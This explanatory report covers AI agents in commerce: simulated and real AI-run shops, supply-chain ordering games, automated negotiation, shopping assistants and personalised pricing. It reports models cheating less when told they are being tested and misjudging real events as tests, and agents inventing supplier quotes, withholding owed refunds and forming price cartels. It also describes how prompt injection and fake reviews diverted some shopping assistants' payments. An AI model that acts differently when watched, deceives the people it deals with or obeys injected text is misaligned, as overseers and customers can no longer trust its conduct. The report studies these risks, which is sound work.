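A model might also misbehave only in a real shop, if it behaves well in simulations because it expects to be graded. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this on a task that invited cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a different kind of task, but they suggest that a clean record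 in a simulation is weaker evidence of good behaviour for the newest models than for older ones.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also run a shop worse. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the benchmark's public description mentions dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds, but an agent that dismissed a complaint as a test in a real shop would be ignoring a customer.

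Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company has published little about how well its latest models do this. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model thought it was being tested were linked to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic says little about whether this made those choices better or worse.

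### Did the instruction cause it?

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told that it will be "judged solely on" its final bank balance, and Sky News reports that Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise that balance. A human sales assistant given the same orders and no other guidance might also invent quotes.

The instruction surely contributes. But Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times in a game where Opus 5 had colluded every time, and GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so a model's training must also affect how it responds to the instruction. Business owners give similar orders and rarely add that the agent must obey competition law, because they expect a manager to know that. Running the same games with an added sentence telling the agent to obey competition law would be more informative. As in the pricing experiments, one sentence might change the agent's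 behavior a lot, and the result might not hold for the next model.

The AI ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News that publicly available models are less likely to scheme like this, because companies put them through final rounds of alignment testing. That is only mildly reassuring, since businesses can already buy many of the models in Andon Labs' rankings.

The real shops don't yet show whether agents would collude outside the simulation. Claudius formed no cartels, but it had no competing seller to collude with. The shops do show how much the simulation leaves out. The simulated machine costs $2 a day and stands where people will buy drinks at a sensible price, while Andon Market has to pay rent and wages and persuade people to come in. Simulated customers also don't invent stories like the one about a staff vote that a real customer used to persuade Claudius to announce a new chief executive.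 High scores in the simulation are therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a real shop at a profit. The false quotes and unpaid refunds in the simulation are more likely to carry over to real shops, because an agent needs only an email account to mislead a supplier.

### Losing money and making it badly

Claudius's mistakes mostly hurt its principal, Anthropic, which could see them in the accounts and had good reason to fix them. A false quote or an unpaid refund, however, improves the accounts, so an owner who checks only the bank balance won't notice a problem. Ordinary business pressure will therefore tend to leave profitable deception in place, even as it removes the mistakes that lose money.

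The Claude models gave discounts too readily in 2025 and were refusing refunds by 2026, so they seem at first to have replaced one fault with another. GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that models can avoid this, since it earned more than any of the models that lied. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol and earned about a quarter less.

Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, behaved better than their predecessors but earned less, though honesty may not be the reason. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8, on its highest setting, wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of the business more than twice as often and may have lost useful details. Opus 5.5 no longer took part in cartels, but it earned less than Opus 5 even though it still lied to suppliers.

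An agent can also do both kinds of harm at once. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. An owner could tell such an agent to stop giving money away, but it may then also stop paying refunds that customers are owed. The owner would find out only by comparing the refunds due with the refunds paid.

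## Automated ordering along a supply chain

When Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss, only one office was affected. Ordering mistakes in a supply chain can spread, because each firm's orders make up its supplier's demand. If a shop orders twice what it needs, its wholesaler has a reason to order more too, and a factory may end up hiring staff to meet demand that never existed. Japanese convenience-store chains gained from pushing their stores to over-order, but orders can swing wildly even when every firm is trying to order the right amount.

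### The beer game

Business schools have taught this lesson since the 1960s with the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how many to make. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. The players all try to keep the whole chain's costs down, but they cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

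Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else changes, but teams' orders tend to surge and then collapse.

A common mistake is to forget beer that is already on its way. Suppose a retailer is 12 cases short of the stock it wants, so it orders 12 extra. Nothing arrives for three weeks, so the retailer is still 12 short in the second and third weeks and orders another 12 each time. Then 36 extra cases arrive and it stops ordering. The wholesaler has seen orders surge and then stop, although customers were buying a steady eight cases a week.

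This tendency for swings in orders to grow from the shop back to the manufacturer is called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after noticing the effect in orders for nappies, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Parents bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more.

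### Why careful firms still over-order

Some of the swing remains even if every firm counts the beer on its way. Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last *p* weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, on the shelf or on order, up to *L* weeks of forecast sales. *L* is the lead time, which *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* (Simchi-Levi) counts as the delivery time plus one period.

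If *p* = 5 and *L* = 2, and sales are 10 cases above normal for one week, the five-week average rises by 2 and the target rises by 4. The retailer orders 14 extra cases, 10 to replace what it sold and 4 to raise its stock. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the retailer orders 4 cases fewer than usual.

Every week's sales affect orders in the same way, at 1 + *L*/*p* times their size at first and −*L*/*p* times later. If sales vary independently from week to week, the variance of orders, a standard measure of how widely they spread around their average, is therefore at least

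(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

times the variance of demand. Here that is 1.4² + 0.4², or 2.12, which makes a typical swing in orders about 46% larger than a typical swing in sales. This is a minimum because many firms also hold a safety stock, and recalculating it every week adds further variation.

Under the formula, averaging demand over 20 weeks instead of five lowers the ratio to 1.22, but the retailer will then be slow to notice a lasting change in demand. Faster delivery also lowers the ratio, without that drawback. A retailer that never changes its target orders what it has just sold, and the ratio is 1.

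The effect compounds further up the chain because each firm bases its forecast on orders that the firm below has already distorted. The table applies the formulas of Chen and colleagues to four firms, each with *p* = 5 and *L* = 2.

| Firm | Order variance if it sees only the orders it receives (at least) | Order variance if it sees what customers buy |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 |
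| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Sharing sales data more than halves the variance in orders at the factory. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), by the same four researchers, points out that sharing cannot eliminate the variance, because every firm still adjusts its target whenever the forecast changes.

Chen and colleagues list other causes, including orders in large batches and frequent price changes, which lead customers to stock up and then stop buying for a while. A pricing program that keeps running short promotions could therefore make it harder for ordering programs further up the chain to order the right amounts.

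### Language models in the game

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with language models. Each agent saw its own stock, the cases it owed, the latest order it had received, and its last order and delivery, then chose how many cases to order. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played in teams. The table gives average costs for the whole chain over 20 weeks.

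| Players | No help | Told what customers buy | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |
| Student teams | $3,207 | | | |

The best model's costs were about 80% below the students' average. An earlier *Harvard Business Review* article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), put the largest saving at 67%, which matches the result for Llama in the table. It is not entirely clear which model did best, because the later paper calls it Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in its cost table.

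The students' average cost makes the models look better by comparison, because four very costly games out of eleven pull it up. The median team spent $1,735, so GPT-5 mini did worse than a typical student team until it got some help. The Qwen model's lead is more convincing, because with both kinds of help its average cost was lower than the $696 spent by the best student team. The researchers also excluded one team that spent $208,920, which would have made the students' average far higher.

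A coordinating agent that could see the whole chain passed on the information about customers but did not decide any orders. Giving the agents five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its ups and downs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with this than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped the agents little and often made their orders swing more. People seem to respond differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock levels made human players' orders steadier.

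The spending limit works because it stops an agent from over-ordering when it runs out of stock. In the later tests, Long and colleagues set the limit at twice total customer demand, but a real firm would not know that demand in advance and would have to guess. The limit has no effect if the guess is too high, while a low guess prevents the agent from ordering enough to meet a real surge in demand.

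As with the pricing prompts, a change in wording can help one model and hurt another. Asking the agents to minimise a weighted average of holding and backlog costs, instead of total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The paper calls the effect on advanced models negligible, but its cost table shows GPT-5 mini's costs rising by 22% and the Qwen model's by 70%.

### The same week, a different order

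The agents' results also vary from run to run, which an average does not show. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping demand identical. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run. The Qwen model's costs averaged $1,585 and reached $2,847 in its worst run.

The researchers call this instability the *agent bullwhip*. The retailer's orders varied little from run to run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and the differences grew as the game went on. The differences persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused them.

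Asking the model for the same order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders noticeably steadier. Voting can remove occasional errors, but not a tendency to overreact to shortages, which magnifies every small difference. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) notes that language models, like people, don't fully account for what they have already ordered.

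Still, agents' orders may be more stable than people's. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found a clear bullwhip effect in teams of identical language-model agents, but the agents' orders varied much less than those of human players in earlier experiments.

Training helped more than voting. Long and colleagues let the Qwen model play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. All four positions shared one model, which learned from the whole chain's experience. In the test, each agent again had information only about its own position, but the chain's average cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and its worst-case cost from $2,847 to $1,353. A spending limit without training cut the average cost by 22% and the worst-case cost by 45%.

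When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. The training that worked needs all four firms' accounts, but the firms in a real chain usually have different owners, and each owner can easily train an agent only on its own accounts. A software supplier could pool the data, but if its customers included competing retailers, it would face some of the same antitrust questions as RealPage. A firm can adopt the spending limit without the others' consent, though it is less effective.

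### Autonomy and performance

Long and colleagues compared agents that all acted alone. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, asked in July whether it matters how independently an agent acts. Their autonomy score is

*w* × (share of tasks the agent set itself) + (1 − *w*) × (share of tasks it did without consulting anyone)

where *w* is the weight a firm gives to initiative. If an agent works on ten tasks, sets six of them itself and consults someone about two, equal weights give it a score of 0.7. The score can change from week to week, so a firm could use it to notice an agent that has gradually stopped asking.

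The researchers tested the score in 240 beer games of ten weeks each. They gave one firm's agent one of five instructions, ranging from leaving every decision to the user to acting entirely alone, and kept the other three agents at the middle level. Greater autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The estimates also pointed to lower costs for the factory and higher costs for the wholesaler, but these could easily be due to chance.

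Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy should depend on a firm's place in the chain, with more freedom for agents near the factory and closer supervision near the customer. The experiment supports that advice only weakly. The simulated user approved every request and added nothing, so agents that consulted it more got no correction or better information. Few agents scored low on autonomy (the average was 0.83), so there is little evidence about cautious ones. The retailer also met only 29% of demand on average. It started with 16 cases, customers wanted 24 in the first three weeks, and a new order took at least four weeks to arrive.

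The finding that more autonomy did not simply improve performance is safer because it needs less evidence. It also fits the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy is separate from capability. But the case of the always-agreeable user shows a weakness in the score. If a manager approves every request without reading it, the score falls even though the software is still making all the decisions.

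### Walmart's negotiations with small suppliers

Companies already let software negotiate some of their purchasing terms. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, about a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, because hiring buyers to deal with them would have cost more than it gained. In 2019 Walmart licensed a negotiating chatbot from Pactum, a California start-up. DeWitt (2022), who revived the project at Walmart International in 2021 after a pandemic delay, describes a three-month pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers and five buyers.

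The pilot covered things Walmart uses, such as shopping trolleys and fleet services, not goods it sells. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took an average of 11 days, according to that account in ProcureCon Supply Chain. Walmart saved 1.5% on the negotiated spending and gained an average of 35 more days to pay. It later extended the system to transport rates and some goods for resale.

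ASCM, a supply-chain association, reports that the system then spread to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and that it reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers, saved 3% on average and handled 2,000 negotiations at once. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) described Walmart as using Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. The savings figures come from Walmart and Pactum, which both have reason to present the project as a success. Pactum claimed in Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. This is higher than the pilot's 1.5%, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

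People at Walmart decide in advance how far the chatbot may go on payment, termination and the prospect of more business, and the chatbot settles with suppliers only within those limits. It is therefore a market agent, but nobody can talk it into terms beyond the limits, as they could with Claudius.

Suppliers can take their time making counteroffers. Fox Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats a Bloomberg report that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and Pactum's *Capture savings* gives 82% for one campaign on payment terms. Those answers are plausible because many of these suppliers had previously had no negotiation at all, but suppliers who like the process can still lose money from it.

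A supplier that sells Walmart $100,000 of goods a year and agrees to the pilot's average terms loses $1,500 to the discount. If it borrows at 8%, waiting 35 more days for payment costs it about another $770. Longer notice or more orders could make that worthwhile, but the savings figures include only Walmart's gains. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* adds that suppliers want to compete on more than price, and that newcomers often suspect buyers of using automated negotiations only to put pressure on existing suppliers.

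### Many buyers, one signal

Walmart's program deals with thousands of suppliers for one buyer. A different risk arises when many buyers' agents order from one supplier. If the agents work alike and receive the same news, they may all order or cut back at the same time, even though each decision makes sense for the individual firm.

Suppose a supplier has 100 cases of beer and ten shops need 12 each. The supplier divides the beer in proportion to their orders, so if every shop orders 12, each gets 10. A shop that orders 15 while the others order 12 gets just over 12, which is what it needs, so each shop has a reason to exaggerate. If all ten order 24, each still gets only 10, but the supplier now has orders for 240 cases when the shops need 120. It may double production just before the shops cancel their excess orders.

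Chen and colleagues describe this kind of over-ordering among human buyers, but software could make it more abrupt. If ten managers each order 20 extra cases before a storm, but do so in ten different weeks, the supplier has to find 20 more cases a week. Ten copies of the same agent reading the same forecast could order all 200 on the same morning.

Shared errors add up in a similar way. Suppose each of the ten agents typically orders 10 cases too many or too few. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the total is typically wrong by about 32 cases, compared with 100 if all ten agents make the same error.

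Using the same model does not necessarily make a supply chain unstable, however. In tests by Long and colleagues, the steadiest agents were copies of one trained model, because it had learned how an order affects the other firms. But the copies worked at different levels of a single chain, and a model trained that way has not learned what happens when nine other shops react as it does.

People have produced the bullwhip effect in real supply chains, as Procter & Gamble found. For language-model agents, the evidence here comes from simulations. Those of Long and Trumpler show swings growing along a chain, but they have only one firm at each level, so they cannot show rival shops ordering together, and that part of the risk rests on theory. Chen and colleagues extended their formula to several retailers and found the same minimum ratio, 2.12 in the example, whether or not the retailers' demand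 moves together. But total demand varies much more when it does, so the same ratio means much larger swings in the retailers' combined orders.

A wholesaler could look for the effect in its own records. After a storm warning or a rumour of shortages, it could compare orders and customer sales at shops that use the same ordering software with those at other shops. If the first group's orders jump on the same day while its sales stay close to the other shops' sales, the wholesaler should check with those shops before ordering more from the factory.

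## Agents on both sides of a sale: effects on consumers

Walmart's chatbot negotiates purchases with human representatives of its suppliers. Consumers can now also delegate purchases to AI assistants that search, ask questions, haggle and pay. If the shop uses an agent too, the two programs can complete a sale before the consumer or anyone at the shop has seen it.

### How assistants could change competition

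Most people compare only a few offers, because comparing takes time and some details are hard to find. For example, a restaurant's website may not say whether there is parking, but an assistant can ask thirty restaurants with almost no effort. If customers then switch to cheaper sellers more readily, sellers have to compete harder.

In the two-seller market, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses one sale to its rival and another because a buyer gives up. If assistants increased the number of sales lost to the rival from one to four, the competitive price would fall from 5.33 to 3.67. But an assistant may match its customer with a preferred product so well that a cheaper substitute loses its appeal. If a price rise of 1 sent only a quarter of a sale to the rival, the competitive price would rise to 6.44. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes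 theoretical work by Lucier and colleagues that finds both effects. Buyers can still gain from lower search costs after sellers adjust their prices, but better-informed searches can weaken competition between sellers.

Easier switching also gives sellers more to gain from avoiding competition. The joint-monopoly price stays at 7, so raising prices to that level from 3.67 would increase each seller's profit by 80%, compared with 12.5% in the original market. Sellers would also gain more from undercutting, but if language models keep prices high, as they did in the laboratory, consumers could lose much of the benefit of better shopping.

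### A market of restaurants and builders

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market with agents on both sides. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, filled it with Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. The larger markets have 100 customers, each with an assistant, and 300 businesses, each with a service agent. A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase goes like this:

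1. The assistant searches a catalogue and gets the names and descriptions of some businesses.
2. It writes to the ones it chooses and asks about prices and extras.
3. Their agents answer and send offers that list items and prices.
4. The assistant pays for one of the offers, which completes the sale.

The researchers score each purchase as

value × fit − price

where the value is twice the average price of the items, and the fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, from a restaurant with parking. The right meal at $18 scores $22. The same meal at a restaurant without parking scores minus $18, as if the customer had thrown it away. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores, so the measure is harsh on near misses. It also leaves out the businesses' profits.

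With an ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu, but no better than a random choice among businesses with both the right menu and the right extras. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The assistants could question businesses and compare their answers, but they were poor at finding the right businesses to ask.

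Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut consumer welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but the consumers it acted for still ended up worse off. Easier search helps consumers only if the assistant can use what it finds, which these models often failed to do.

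### Fast offers and false claims

One reason is that the assistants hardly compared offers. They took the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never took the third. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same work, reports first-offer rates from 80% for the open model GPT-OSS-20B to 100% for GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a quick reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

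Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a later offer is better, as when a restaurant that answers in one second charges $24 and one that answers in five charges $18. The slower restaurant gains nothing from its lower price and has good reason to spend its money on faster software. A marketplace may be able to fix this fairly simply by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together, since the stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

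Businesses can also lie to an assistant. The researchers added fake awards and reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, to some business descriptions. They also tried prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the assistant, such as one to always choose a particular restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly resisted them, although the most aggressive prompt injection worked on Gemini in some restaurant purchases. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small model Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

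These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist such tricks better. But a trick that no longer works on other assistants could still work on a free or outdated one, and dishonest businesses would have a reason to keep using it as long as some customers had such assistants.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

A weaker model can cost its user money even without deception. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents received the list price. Only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost, estimated by GPT-4o, and only the buyer's agent received the budget. The budget ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's cost, so in some negotiations the right decision was not to make a deal. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model,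 including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

The table compares three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest. The first two columns show each weaker model's results when bargaining against DeepSeek-R1, relative to two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with each other. The last two columns are based on all the negotiations.

| Model | Extra paid as buyer | Revenue lost as seller | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
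|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 14% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 8% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 7% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Weak agents seem to hurt sellers more than buyers, partly because evenly matched agents already settle close to the list price. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled at an average of 6% below it, so a buyer that didn't haggle at all would pay only about 6.5% more. A seller can lose much more before the price falls to its cost. Its profit also falls by a larger percentage than its revenue. If a product costs the seller 80 and would have sold for 100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from 20 to 6.

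The models went over budget only when the budget was below the list price. The averages in the table therefore understate the risk for people with smaller budgets, who can least afford to overspend.

Some buying agents with budgets above the list price revealed them when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, partly because a buyer who cannot afford the list price can only buy at a discount. Still, it seems sensible to give a bargaining agent a limit below the most one could pay.

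### Did people notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each volunteer's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the market where employees exchanged the goods afterward, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

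Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the real one, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned this only after completing a survey about all four sets of results.

People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The gap for buyers is much wider than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because a second-hand bike has no list price to limit what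 a poor negotiator pays.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes both models.

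A bad deal might still go unnoticed. The seller of the bike could not have known from a sale at $38 that another agent would have got $65. Someone shopping with a real assistant would know even less than these participants, who saw the results of all four markets.

Participants who told their agents to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell, and they did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, one sentence of instructions changed prices a great deal. A customer with a weak agent probably can't make up for it by telling it to bargain hard.

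### Who keeps the savings

Assistants can also save consumers money by helping them avoid fees. Huang and Xiao mention a field experiment by Lu, Markovits and colleagues in which a shopping tool showed people the full price, including fees that sellers usually add late in the purchase. The tool eliminated most of the overcharge for its users. But sellers who lose fee income may raise their advertised prices, which customers without an assistant would also pay.

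Suppose each rental costs a car rental company $80 a day. The company advertises $70 and collects another $10 from every renter for a preselected add-on. If half the renters get assistants that cancel the add-on, the company collects only $5 per renter on average and has to raise the advertised rate to $75 to break even. Renters with an assistant now pay $75 instead of $80, and the others make up the difference by paying $85.

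Huang and Xiao tested this in a simulated rental market where language models played the renters, the assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged a refuelling fee, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves, and a fee for an add-on, which an assistant could cancel online. The researchers gave half of the 200 renters an assistant and kept a separate group that never got one. They ran each market twice, once with companies that could not change their terms and once with companies that could.

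When the companies' terms were fixed, renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day on average. When the companies could respond, the saving fell by about a third, to $8.70. The companies raised their daily rates by $4.40 and recovered just over half of the fee revenue they had lost.

Renters without an assistant paid only about $0.40 a day more, with a statistical range from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. A simpler simulation, in which companies followed fixed rules, had predicted an extra $3.60. The companies run by language models also cut or dropped their fees, and a dropped fee disappears for all renters, including those without an assistant. It took many markets to establish the result, because renters without an assistant paid $1.70 more in the first ten markets but slightly less than before in the next twenty.

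The effect also depended on the companies. Huang and Xiao ran seven versions of the market with different models, rules or control over fees. On average, renters without an assistant paid anywhere from $5.60 a day more to $4.70 a day less, depending on the version. They tended to lose where companies had earned a lot from fees before assistants were introduced, and to gain where fees were already low.

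In one version, the researchers announced that the companies' own pricing tool would set the fees. The share of the time that companies charged no fees rose from 19% to 89%, because so many customers avoided fees that they were no longer profitable. The assistants' average saving over the whole run fell from $10.40 to $5.10, largely because there was less to cancel. In this case, the pricing tool gave renters without an assistant much of the benefit of having one.

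The simulated renters were unlike most people. They read the contract terms on 82.5% of days, whereas tracking of real shoppers suggests that 0.1% to 1% open such terms. They also failed to get a car on about one day in six and had to take taxis for $120. Avoiding those taxi trips accounts for $3.70 of the $8.70 saving. Most people who need a rental car manage to book one, so the remaining $5 is a better guide to what an assistant might save them.

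Companies can also respond more crudely, by allowing cancellation only by phone. When simulated companies did this, the share of add-ons cancelled in time with an assistant's help fell from 97% to 13%. Few of them did so, but real companies may do it more often. Huang and Xiao note that some businesses have already sued buying agents or used technical barriers to keep them out.

### A different price for each customer

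The companies in that simulation charged everyone the same rate for the same package. With personalised pricing, a seller charges customers different prices for the same product based on data about them. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study in which Dubé and Misra used machine learning to set such prices. They estimated that profit would be 19% higher and consumer surplus 23% lower than with the best single price, although more than 60% of customers got a lower price. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

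These results are compatible because a few customers can lose more than many others gain. Suppose an online service costs nothing to supply and has ten potential customers. Two would pay up to $15, two up to $10 and six up to $3.50. The most profitable single price is $10, which four people pay, so revenue is $40 and consumer surplus is $10. If the seller learns roughly what each customer would pay and charges the three groups $14, $10 and $3, revenue rises to $66. Six customers see a lower price and start using the service, but each gains only $0.50. The two who would pay $15 lose $4 each, and consumer surplus falls to $5.

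Whether that is bad depends on who the customers are. If those who would pay $3.50 are poor, personalised pricing lets them buy something they previously could not afford. But people may also be willing to pay a lot because they urgently need a product or cannot buy it elsewhere.

Customers who find out they paid more than others can punish the seller by buying less. Xie also cites a study by Anderson and Simester of customers who had recently paid more for an item that the shop later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the shop's most valuable customers. A seller whose software maximizes only this month's profit would not account for those lost orders.

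Buying agents could make personalised pricing harder by withholding their customers' data, or easier by disclosing it. An agent that reveals its budget, as some did in the bargaining experiment, shows the seller the most it can charge.

### How shoppers uncovered Instacart's price tests

The US grocery platform Instacart was showing people different prices for the same products. A shopper normally sees only one price, so detecting this took a coordinated test. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union recruited volunteers, who took part mostly by video call. The volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same store into their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use the results of 193 of the 437 participants.

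Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and up to 23% above it. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Totals for whole baskets differed by about 7%. Some shoppers also saw a higher crossed-out "original" price on the same bottle of ketchup, which made their discount look larger, although everyone's final price was $4.99.

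The tests used technology from Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022. Instacart advertised that it could raise a shop's sales by 1–3%, and told retailers that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

This was probably not personalised pricing. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, income, race, gender or past use of Instacart, and the company said it had assigned people to prices at random. But a retailer can use a random test to learn how much more it can charge, and Instacart's documents describe tools that use customer data to target offers. The company acknowledged that food brands could use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

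Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the price differences could cost a family $1,200 a year is too high for a typical shopper. The estimate is 7% of $17,424, Instacart's figure for a family's annual grocery spending. A family would pay that much more than another only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and always got the highest prices while the other always got the lowest. With random tests, much of the difference would even out over a year.

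The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission, and Reuters reported that the commission was investigating, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On 22 December, Instacart ended all tests of item prices, saying they had "missed the mark for some customers" and left people questioning the prices they saw. It again denied having used personal data. Retailers and brands can still test discounts and promotions on the platform. In January, New York's attorney general asked the company for more information, citing the state's price disclosure law.

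Public anger ended the tests before any court had ruled on them. An assistant working for one person could not have uncovered the tests, because it would have seen only the prices offered to that person. A company that runs assistants for thousands of shoppers could automatically compare the prices each is offered, if it chose to and the shoppers agreed.

### Two fair agents that cannot agree

A seller that personalises prices need not charge each customer the most they would pay. It could promise to leave each buyer a fair share of the product's value, and a buyer could tell its agent to insist on the same share. In Xie's model, the two may still fail to trade.

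Suppose both rules say that the buyer should keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates that the product is worth $120 to this customer, so it asks for $96. The buyer's agent estimates $100 and will pay at most $80. Each follows the same rule honestly, but there is no sale. In general, they can trade only if

(1 − seller's promised share) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − buyer's required share) × buyer's estimate

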